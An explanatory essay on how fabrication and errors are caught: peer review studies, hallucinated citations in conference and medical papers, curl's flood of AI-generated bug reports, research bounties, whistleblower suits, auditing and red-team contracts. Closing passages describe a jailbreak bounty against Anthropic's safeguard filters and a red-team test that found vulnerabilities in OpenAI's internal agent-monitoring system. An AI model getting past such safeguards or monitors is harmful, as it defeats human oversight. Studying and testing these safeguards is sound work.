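The two best-known experiments on how well reviewers find errors are old and come from the BMJ, a British medical journal. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two of the eight.

Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger experiment in 2008. They altered three reports of randomized trials so that each contained nine major errors, and recruited 607 reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. They found 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors on average, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Some reviewers had been trained, but this made little difference. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* notes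 that in studies of this kind no reviewer found every error and some found none.

A journal rarely relies on one reviewer, so these averages understate what a group would find. If three reviewers each independently had a 29 percent chance of noticing any given error, together they would notice about 64 percent of the errors. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors. The planted errors were flaws of method and reporting that a careful reader could find in the paper itself. Someone who invents data can make the numbers consistent, so reviewers would probably catch fabrication less often.

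### What journals find when they ask for the data

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) provides evidence on how access to data affects the detection of false data. John Carlisle, a British anesthetist, assessed 526 trials submitted to a journal he helped edit. For 153 of them, he had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements. For the other 373, he had only the paper, public records and the authors' earlier work. He found false data in 44 percent of the trials with spreadsheets and 2 percent of those without.

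A typical paper gives averages for about five patient characteristics, such as age and height, while the median spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells. Carlisle colored the cells by value, plotted the columns and searched for repeated sequences. He still missed some. In one case, he did not notice repeated numbers until the authors had revised the paper four times. They explained that a medical student had made up the data. In another case, the journal had already published the trial when he obtained its spreadsheet of 536 rows. He saw copied blocks when he sorted the patients by age, height and weight.

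The trials with spreadsheets and those without were not directly comparable. Until early 2019 the journal asked for spreadsheets mainly when a trial looked suspicious. It then began asking all authors from the seven countries that submitted the most papers, but Carlisle still found false data in more than 40 percent of the spreadsheets from that later period. He judged every trial himself, knowing who had written it and where. His definition of false data also includes incorrect calculations, which can be honest mistakes. He used a stricter category, "zombie", for trials so flawed that he would expect a journal to retract them. These made up 26 percent of the trials with spreadsheets and 1 percent of those without. The weaknesses in the comparison make the exact percentages uncertain, but it is hard to see how they could explain most of the gap.

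Journals can often get the data if they ask before publication. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports that the same journal requested patient data from 68 trials during peer review and received it from 59. Most authors had not mentioned in their papers whether the data were available. Bramley suggests that they cooperated because they still wanted the journal to accept their work, an incentive that disappears after publication. The request also prompted some authors to check their own work. Six groups reported errors they wanted to correct, and one withdrew its paper without supplying any data.

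But when a journal rejects a fabricated trial, the authors can still publish it elsewhere. Carlisle found that 24 of the trials in which he had identified false data were later published, only three of them in his own journal. He also reports that his journal had great difficulty getting universities to investigate.

### Fake references as a test of peer review

Proving that a dataset is fabricated may require the author's files, but anyone can look up a reference. Fake references therefore show whether reviewers check evidence when they have access to it.

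In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) audited papers that had passed review at three AI conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work did not exist or the list of authors was substantially wrong, and ignored ordinary mistakes such as a wrong year or a variant spelling of a name. Their program, RefChecker, looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for any it cannot find.

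Usually, fewer than 1 percent of references failed this test. But a paper has many references, and in 2025 about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security contained at least two that were likely hallucinated. Some award-winning papers also contained likely hallucinations. Scanning one whole conference cost about four cents per paper.

GPTZero, a Canadian startup that sells a similar tool, found a lower rate for NeurIPS. It scanned more than 4,000 accepted papers from 2025 and found over 100 hallucinated citations in at least 53 of them, or about 1 percent of the papers (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). The gap is wide, especially since Russinovich and colleagues counted only papers with two or more hallucinated citations. The two teams used different tools, and GPTZero had a person confirm every citation its software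 flagged, so the true rate remains uncertain. Both counts include only papers that reviewers had already approved.

The problem arose even though NeurIPS had instructed its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations. Each paper had at least three reviewers, and each of them could leave the tedious work to the others. NeurIPS may also have made checking harder by barring reviewers from sharing a submission with any large language model, which would seem to rule out checkers built on one. The organizers could have run a scan themselves. At four cents a paper, scanning all 21,575 main-track submissions would have cost less than $900, not counting the time people would have needed to confirm the results.

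Fake references are also increasing in other fields. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all papers from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one reference to a nonexistent work, and half of those came from the most recent conference.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues published the main study in biomedicine as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* summarizes it. The team scanned about 2.5 million open-access papers and found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 of them. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had a fake reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate began to climb steeply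 in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread.

Topaz's count is probably too low. The team checked 97.1 million references that had a standard identifier and left out about 28 million others, even though invented works often have no working identifier. Practical Neurology adds that the team estimated how many of the flagged references were really fake, but not how many fakes it had missed. A reader of Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn papers, found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching reference lists for works supposedly by both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". One was in a materials science journal outside the scope of Topaz's study.

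*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), another large audit, included papers that had not gone through peer review. Its estimated rates of fake references for 2025, as reported in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), were 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before review, and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive of mostly reviewed articles. If reviewers routinely removed fake references, the rate in PubMed Central would probably be lower. But the two archives differ in authors and topics, so the comparison does not prove that review has no effect.

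### How conferences and journals have responded

The strictest response came from ACL, a language technology conference. Reviewers for its 2026 meeting identified many nonexistent references, and the organizers rejected the submissions containing them. The organizers then checked the final versions of accepted papers and found more than 100 that cited nonexistent works. According to ACL, software flagged the references and senior organizers confirmed them by hand. The organizers rejected these papers too, although they knew that some authors might have booked travel. Authors who wanted to resubmit had to go through the normal process.

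ICLR treats hallucinated references as an ethics violation and rejects papers that contain them. It uses software that detects AI-written text to choose papers for closer inspection, but protects authors from the software's false alarms by taking no action until a senior volunteer finds concrete evidence of a violation. It also guards against false alarms by reviewers, whose own papers can be rejected if their reviews contain false claims or invented references. ICLR announced no comparable penalty for reviewers who miss an author's fabrications. Goldman reports that ICLR has hired GPTZero to check future submissions during peer review.

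NeurIPS's 2025 rules allowed it to revoke a paper's publication if the authors had used AI-generated references without verifying them. But after GPTZero published its count, the conference's board said that a few incorrect references did not necessarily invalidate a paper. An author might, for example, have given a chatbot a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the citation. A blog post, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), objected that this signaled tolerance and tempted authors to "keep taking their chances". The board was right that a paper's results can hold up despite a bad reference, but leniency also makes careless use of AI less risky for authors. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS calls hallucinated citations a violation of its code of conduct.

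Journals and archives are adopting similar checks. The Lancet uses software to screen new submissions for references the software cannot verify, and rejects papers with inappropriate hallucinated citations, senior editor Sabine Kleinert told 林 (2026) in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*. Tay reports that the paper archive arXiv may ban authors for a year if there is incontrovertible evidence that they failed to check AI-generated material.

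Editors and researchers disagree more about papers already in print. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly so that authors will take more care. Topaz favors a correction when one or two fake references are incidental to the findings, which may be true of many papers in the study, since 91 percent had no more than two. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* proposes judging fake references by their role in the paper. In a review article that draws its conclusions from earlier studies, the cited works serve as data, so inventing one could amount to fabricating data. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers.

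### What an automated check catches and misses

A program that looks up references is a neutral checker. It is best at finding works that do not exist, but a person needs to confirm its warnings. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) checked 5,514 references in surveys of AI research and initially failed to match 939 of them. It attributed 78.5 percent of these failures to errors in extracting the text and 16.4 percent to broken links. Only 5.1 percent, or about 48 references, appeared not to exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references from papers on computing education by hand and could confirm only 30 as hallucinated.

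Programs can also accept a fake reference if they check too little. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some of the references Topaz's team flagged combined an invented title with an identifier that led to an unrelated paper. A program that tested only whether the link worked would accept them, so programs also need to compare the title and authors. Kleinert warns that current tools cannot always recognize highly realistic AI-generated references.

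A real paper cited for a claim it does not support is harder to detect than an invented one. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones, and that "we are far from being able to even detect them". *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* suggests that authors submit a short note explaining how their sources support a few key claims. Reviewers could then check those claims without reading everything in the reference list.

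The cited paper may also exist but report invented data. *Paper mills* are businesses that produce fake studies and sell authorship of them. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identified 17 reviews in the life sciences that each cited such studies at least three times. One of these reviews was cited in a 2023 federal rule that added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. Checking that a cited work exists would not catch a published paper-mill study. To find out whether the study's patients existed, someone would need records like those Carlisle requested.

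### Volunteers who find fraud after publication

Curious readers uncover much of the fraud that becomes public. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that a librarian named Waite looked up the 14 references in an article on mental health after bowel surgery and found that 12 did not exist. Other volunteers look for duplicated images or reanalyze published data. Unlike reviewers, who get whatever paper the editor sends, they can choose papers that look suspicious and spend months on a single case. But most are unpaid, and no one is responsible for the papers they never look at.

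Looking for fabrication can damage a volunteer's career. David Broockman was a graduate student when he found irregularities in a well-known political science paper in the journal Science on changing people's minds through conversation. Baldwin says most of Broockman's advisers and fellow researchers urged him not to dig into the data, because they feared other academics would see him as a troublemaker and not hire him. Confidential complaints are safer, but journals do not always keep them confidential. When Mol and colleagues contacted editors, some copied the complainant into their letters to authors, and one named the complainant in an editorial.

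Accused scientists have also sued. In 2023 Francesca Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School, sued Harvard and the three professors behind the blog Data Colada for defamation after the blog published evidence of fabricated data in four of her papers. Gino denied fabricating anything and sought at least $25 million. A federal judge dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024, but by then the bloggers had needed lawyers for more than a year, and supporters had donated over $300,000 for their defense. Anonymity offers critics some protection. The cancer researcher Fazlul Sarkar sued anonymous commenters on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, after a university withdrew a job offer. In 2016 a Michigan appeals court ruled that the commenters could remain anonymous.

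Scientists who are mistakenly accused can also suffer serious harm. In the 1980s Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher, could not replicate her supervisor Thereza Imanishi-Kari's published results, and eventually accused her of misrepresenting data. Congress held hearings, the Secret Service examined the laboratory's notebooks, and one of Imanishi-Kari's coauthors resigned as a university president. Investigators finally cleared Imanishi-Kari of deliberate wrongdoing. Baldwin thinks both women were arguably acting in good faith.

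## Bounties: paying outsiders to prove a flaw

Software companies often pay outsiders to find flaws, work that outsiders in science usually do for nothing. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer of money to anyone who finds a security flaw, or *vulnerability*, in a product and proves it to the owner. Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026).

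A bounty gives nobody a duty to detect flaws. Anyone who searches carries the whole burden of proof and usually earns nothing if they find no flaw. If nobody reports anything, people go on using the product. As with a published paper, anyone can still object years later.

### From scope to payment

A bounty program first publishes its scope, the list of products and kinds of flaws it will pay for. *Raising the bar*, from the code-sharing site GitHub, excludes most cases in which users were harmed because they chose to trust a stranger's code. A narrow scope saves the company work, but it gives outsiders no reason to look for flaws outside it.

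Breaking into someone else's system can be a crime, so programs also state which tests they permit. Node.js, a volunteer project whose software runs many web servers, tells researchers to work in isolated environments, leave other users' data alone, and stop at once if they accidentally gain unauthorized access.

The finder then sends the company a private report, ideally with a *reproducer*, a script that triggers the flaw when the company runs it. Whoever judges the report can then see the flaw directly, while few courts or journals can check their evidence this way. If the report has no reproducer, the people who receive it have to write one.

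During *triage*, staff or volunteers check whether each reported flaw is real, new and in scope, then rate its severity. Node.js' *Security Reporting* promises an acknowledgment within five days and a fuller answer within ten, except when the project's volunteers are on holiday. Many programs receive reports through a platform such as HackerOne, which also records how each reporter's earlier submissions fared.

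The reward depends on the flaw's severity, which the company paying it usually rates. The company can therefore save money and avoid embarrassment by calling a serious flaw minor. But curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, publishes its ratings and invites objections. Stenberg adds in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that if curl refuses to list a real flaw in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, someone else will, because the catalog has an appeals process.

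### The curl bounty and its fabricated reports

Daniel Stenberg founded curl and still leads its development. In *The pressure*, he writes that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in devices from phones to cars. The project opened its bounty in April 2019, with money from a donation-funded pool called the Internet Bug Bounty. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By January 2026 the program had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

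For years, more than 15 percent of the reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 percent. By then anyone could ask a chatbot to find a flaw and make it sound alarming, then forward the answer without understanding it. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts an example from a talk by Stenberg. A May 2025 report claimed a new kind of attack on curl, but it named a function that does not exist in curl and included fake output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. Stenberg admitted to wasting far too much time on it.

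Here the challenger had made up the evidence. The 5 percent figure does not measure how often this happened, because the rejected reports also included honest mistakes and ordinary bugs that posed no security risk. In his slides, Stenberg estimates that AI-generated junk makes up 30 to 70 percent of submissions, but he says the exact rate is hard to assess.

False alarms of either kind burden the people who judge them. Reporters to curl lost almost nothing by being wrong, but its volunteers had to reject between five and six reports for every real flaw when the confirmation rate was 15 percent, and 19 when it was 5 percent.

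The volunteers tried less drastic remedies first. In May 2025 they began asking every reporter about AI use and banning anyone who sent AI-generated junk. Three or four reporters admitted using AI before the admissions stopped, and anyone banned could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule worked somewhat better but still didn't solve the problem.

An excerpt from curl's own discussions shows that in August 2025 the project planned to leave HackerOne and to drop the rewards only if that did not help. Instead, it did both at the end of January 2026, when it stopped paying bounties and moved its reports to GitHub. According to the new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

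A month later the volunteers found GitHub's reporting tools inadequate and returned to HackerOne, still without offering rewards. The reports they received there were much better.

| Period | Rewards | Platform | Volume | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
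| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Down substantially | No figure |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double 2025 | 15–16% |

### Why the reports improved

Because curl changed two things at once while AI models were also improving, its figures alone don't show what made the difference. But other evidence helps narrow it down.

Ending the rewards probably drove away some people who were only guessing, but it cannot explain why twice as many reports then arrived. Rewards alone did not cause the original flood either, since HackerOne found that report volume stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year at other open-source programs that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Nor were rewards necessary for an increase. A developer at Stenberg's talk described a 600 percent rise at a project that had never paid for reports.

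The change of platform explains even less of the improvement. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) suspected that February might have been quiet partly because people did not yet know where to send their reports. But report quality stayed high after curl returned to HackerOne, so leaving the platform cannot have caused the lasting improvement.

Better AI models are the most likely main cause of the improvement in reports. In May 2025, Stenberg wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that he had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help. By April 2026, nearly every report involved AI, and the confirmation rate had returned to its old level. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) also describes an informal social media poll of other open-source projects. Developers from 27 of them, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, confirmed the trend. Those projects had not all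 ended a bounty at the same time, so the end of a bounty is unlikely to explain the trend they shared.

But better models did not improve reports everywhere. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings. Curl's reports improved that same month. Perhaps better models helped careful reporters everywhere, while rewards still attracted people who did not check the models' output.

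### After the junk, too many real flaws

Accurate reports were exhausting too. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and a volunteer cannot dismiss a detailed and plausible report at a glance. In July the project refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The backlog the volunteers feared did not build up. They received seven reports in the first week of August and confirmed one.

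Most of the flaws were minor. But in September a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used Anthropic's OSS Scanner to find one that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023.

In November the same scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one batch. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the volunteers confirmed five, or 11 percent, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backward, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The confirmation rate was low partly because curl had begun to treat far-fetched flaws as ordinary bugs. Still, 41 of the 45 findings identified a real defect, so most of the false alarms in this batch were exaggerated reports of real bugs.

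By that point curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as its bounty had paid for in nearly seven years. Since 26 October it has asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public, so that others can help assess them. Attackers can read those reports too, but Stenberg saw no way to avoid that. Node.js had debated a similar change in February. Its security lead argued that anyone with a capable model could find the same bugs, so keeping the reports private protected very little.

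### How other programs have responded

Several programs now demand stronger proof. GitHub requires a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, and holds submitters responsible for checking their reports, whatever tools they used. Minor findings that lead to a fix earn company merchandise instead of cash. In July, GitHub also split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

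Google's experience suggests that requiring proof may not be enough. In March 2026 it demanded better evidence from people reporting flaws in its open-source software, because many AI-generated reports contained hallucinated accounts of how to trigger a flaw, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). In early October it temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bug bounty for that software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) attributes the freeze to invalid AI-generated submissions that overwhelmed reviewers. Requiring a demonstration saves reviewers little time if they still have to open every report to check whether the demonstration works.

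Software could do some of that work. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, publishes a checklist for AI agents that help with its reports. The agent should run the demonstration and reject the report if the flaw does not appear. It should also reject demonstrations that start from conditions impossible on the real network. A program that only ran the demonstration would miss this problem.

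Reputation scores filter people before anyone reads their reports. Node.js began requiring a minimum score on HackerOne after it received more than 30 invalid reports between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026, according to the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports the project. A banned reporter cannot get around this with a new account, because new accounts have no score, but the requirement also blocks honest newcomers. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) tells them to contact the security team through a chat service instead. This could affect many people, since Stenberg notes that most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never contacted it before.

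Deposits make reporters pay for false alarms. Cohen argues in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that even $100 would make a huge difference. If reporters lose $100 whenever a report fails, trying for a $500 reward is profitable only when the chance of success exceeds one in six. For a $10,000 reward, a 1 percent chance is enough, so a small flat deposit does little to stop people from labeling every report critical.

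Under Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, people lose their deposit if they deliberately exaggerate a flaw's severity or submit spam or AI-generated reports, but get it back if they were honestly wrong. This protects good-faith reporters as long as Cantina can tell them apart from the rest, which is harder now that careful researchers also write their reports with AI. The Ethereum Foundation avoids that judgment by charging everyone a small nonrefundable fee. The curl project rejected a fee because international payments and refund disputes would create more work and some people with real findings would stay away.

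Other programs stopped paying. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April 2026 because of low-quality reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded rewards for curl and Node.js, also paused, but HackerOne attributed that pause to a shift in the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js ended its rewards because it had no budget of its own to fund them.

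There is little evidence on whether most of these measures work. curl appears to be the only one of these programs to have published confirmation rates from before and after its changes. Its July pause also showed that a project can stop taking reports for a month without a surge afterward. Node.js, GitHub, Cantina and the Ethereum Foundation explain why they adopted their rules but do not appear to have published figures on how many false or real reports the rules prevented.

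### Bounties from AI developers

AI developers also offer bounties for ways around the safeguards on their models. Google has a separate reward program for flaws in its AI products. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a single method of getting a Claude model to answer ten forbidden questions despite a new set of filters. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded.

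In February 2025 the company opened a revised version to the public for about a week. This time 339 people took part. Four got through all eight levels of the test, one of them with a single general method, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total. The two rounds are not directly comparable, because the revised filters blocked fewer harmless requests. But the result is a reason for caution about any unclaimed bounty, since the product may be sound or the right person may not have tried yet.

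### ERROR: a bounty for mistakes in science

Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, cofounded Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research (ERROR), a bounty program for published research. The University of Bern's *ERROR* describes how the program selects influential papers, initially in psychology, and pays someone to search the text, data and code for errors. Reviewers can earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs for the review, and up to 2,500 francs in total with bonuses for serious errors.

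Unlike a typical software bounty, ERROR pays reviewers even if they find no errors. This addresses the verifier's dilemma, in which checkers lose interest when errors are rare. ERROR's staff, rather than the paper's authors or its reviewer, decide how serious each error is, so a reviewer cannot earn a bonus just by calling a typo a serious error.

The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* covers the first completed review, which ERROR posted in May 2024. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, examined a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa, on how to measure the brain's ability to stop an action. Part of the paper surveyed earlier studies, and Poldrack checked a tenth of them. He found a coding mistake in one figure, some overlooked studies and several wrongly copied values, none of which changed the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck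 every study, and they found more mistakes but also made new ones. The journal's editor decided no correction was necessary.

Wessel compared ordinary peer review to having a stranger comment on your outfit, and ERROR to having someone comment on you naked. Poldrack enjoyed reviewing for ERROR more than ordinary peer review because he only had to establish whether the work was correct. Both men treated the errors as a normal part of research, and the project hopes to spread that attitude.

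However, ERROR is poorly suited to catching fabrication because it reviews a paper only if the authors agree. They receive a small fee for taking part and must commit to acting on the findings. An author who invented data would have good reason to refuse. The need for consent also limits which honest papers ERROR can check. Wessel offered a paper he had written alone, so that no former student without a permanent job would suffer if Poldrack found a serious mistake.

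Although the project pays far more than journals do, it was short of reviewers by April 2026. Carefully searching someone's data and code takes expertise and many hours, and the University of Bern acknowledges in its description of the project that people who look for errors have little to gain and much to lose. The four-year budget of 250,000 francs would cover only 100 reviews at the maximum payment, even if the project had no other expenses.

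### Whistleblower rewards

American law offers far larger rewards to people who expose fabricated research, if the government paid for the work. The Civil War-era False Claims Act lets a private person sue, on the government's behalf, anyone who knowingly obtained federal money through false statements. The defendant may owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The person who sued usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government takes over the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not.

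Sholto David, a biologist in Wales, searches published papers for images that appear more than once under different labels. In January 2024 he wrote a blog post about papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, which soon moved to retract six papers and correct 31 others. He also sued under the False Claims Act. In December 2025 Dana-Farber agreed to pay $15 million and admitted that 14 publications from federally funded research contained misrepresented or duplicated images and data. David received 17.5 percent, about $2.6 million, which is roughly a thousand times ERROR's maximum payment.

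David did not need access to the laboratory or the authors' consent, because the evidence was visible in the published images. An outsider would find it much harder to prove that numbers in a spreadsheet were invented. The largest research case of this kind came from an insider, Joseph Thomas, a former laboratory analyst at Duke University. He alleged that a colleague had falsified data used to win federal grants. Duke paid $112.5 million in 2019, and Thomas received $33.75 million.

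The law discourages false alarms in ways that a bug bounty does not. A complaint has to describe the fraud in detail, and it stays secret at first while the government investigates. Lawyers commonly take these cases for a share of the reward, so they have a reason to turn down weak ones. If the government does not join the suit and it proves clearly frivolous, the court can make the person who brought it pay the defendant's legal fees.

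These safeguards also make the process slow and exclude many real fabrications. The law does not cover honest errors, and it offers no reward for exposing a fake study that used no federal money. A court will generally dismiss a suit based on allegations that are already public unless the person suing was an original source of the information. Someone who confirms another volunteer's discovery is therefore unlikely to receive anything.

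## Red-team and audit contracts: adversaries hired by the party they test

Bounty hunters and whistleblowers choose their own targets and work from whatever they can see. Red teams attack an organization as a real adversary would, and auditors check its statements. Both usually get much better access. In return, they work under a contract with the organization they are testing, and that organization may decide where they can look and whom they can tell.

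### What the contract fixes

Before a red team starts, the team and the client agree in writing on which buildings or computer systems the team may attack, when, and how. These *rules of engagement* usually forbid anything that could damage live systems and name someone to call if a test goes wrong. They also give the team legal permission to break in.

The permission has to come from someone entitled to give it. In September 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test several courthouses, and sheriff's deputies arrested two Coalfire employees inside one at night. The men carried a letter of authorization, but the sheriff argued that the state could not approve a break-in at a building the county owned. Prosecutors charged the two with burglary, later reduced the charge to trespassing, and dropped the case in January 2020.

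A red team's report normally goes to the client alone, and a confidentiality clause stops the team from publishing it. The client can fix a flaw or ignore it without anyone outside knowing. Contracts also commonly cap what the team owes if it misses something, often at the size of its fee, so the client and its customers bear most of the resulting losses.

### Finding a way in and checking a statement

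A red team needs to find only one way in, and it can prove success by demonstrating the attack. Failure to find one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, as is an unclaimed bounty.

An auditor has to decide whether a statement, such as a company's annual accounts, is true. The auditor needs a sample of records that covers the whole statement and a standard for how much error is acceptable, because a single correct entry or small mistake does not settle the question.

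Unlike peer reviewers and opposing lawyers, auditors have a clear duty to detect at least some fabrication. In many countries this duty comes from International Standard on Auditing 240, which is written by the IAASB. A company's management and the people who oversee it have the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud (IAASB, 2025). The auditor must plan and carry out the audit to obtain "reasonable assurance" that fraud has not made the accounts materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but not a guarantee. American rules for auditing public companies impose essentially the same duty.

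The board's revised standard applies only to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Until then, auditors may accept records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise, and they are not expected to be experts in authenticating documents. The revision drops the principle that auditors may accept records as genuine, according to Ciferi, a publisher of audit templates. The IAASB also lists new requirements on professional skepticism and a "fraud lens" that auditors must apply when they assess risks.

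The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows the danger of accepting records too easily. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, refused to approve the latest accounts because €1.9 billion supposedly held in two Philippine banks did not appear to exist. EY had approved the accounts for earlier years, reportedly relying on documents from Wirecard and a trustee to verify some of the money when it could have asked the bank directly. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from new audits of public-interest companies, but red teams have no comparable regulator.

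### Who pays the checker: the Gujarat trial

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. The strongest evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, about half of which stayed in the existing system.

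The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the remaining plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not choose a lenient auditor or reward one. Independent technicians then returned to some plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

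The plants responded by polluting less, since false reports no longer let them avoid the cost of cleaning up. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful only at the plants with the new rules, so the difference came from their incentives rather than a lack of skill. But because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much central payment would achieve without random assignment or repeat measurements. The trial also used evidence that a second technician could measure again at the chimney. If an auditor relies on a company's own files, a second auditor may read the same false files.

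### When the client dislikes the result

Honest findings can still have no effect if the client controls the test. In summer 2002, US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million war game that combined computer simulation with live exercises. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, which represented an unnamed state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side could not intercept them. After the American side gave him an ultimatum, he struck first with missiles and small boats, sinking 16 simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier.

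The organizers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. This was defensible because thousands of troops were available for only a few weeks and the command had other ideas to test. But the organizers then told Van Riper's side to switch on its air-defense radars where American forces could destroy them, and forbade it to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper stopped commanding when he found that his subordinates were getting orders that overrode his. The American side won, and the command's own report later acknowledged that the organizers had constrained the opposing force until the outcome was scripted.

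Van Riper was free to attack at first, but the organizers worked for the command whose ideas he was testing, and they could change the rules once he succeeded. The public learned of the dispute that August because an email he wrote reached the Army Times.

The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security has more independence, because federal law protects the office's audits from most interference and requires it to report to Congress. In 2015 its undercover testers tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints. ABC News reported on 1 June that screeners had missed them in 67 of 70 tests. That day the department's secretary reassigned the acting head of the screening agency and ordered new training and tests of the equipment.

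Screeners record only what they find, so the agency's ordinary statistics could not have shown how much they missed. The testers knew what was in each bag and could count the misses. (The planted errors proposed for blockchains work similarly, but they are mainly meant to give checkers a reason to keep checking.) Even though the test was independent, its detailed results were classified, and the public learned of them only through a leak. When investigators repeated the tests in 2017, the failure rate was still around 80 percent, according to ABC News.

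### Outside assessments of AI developers

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done both kinds of work for AI developers. In a red-team exercise listed in METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has said it patched those affecting systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

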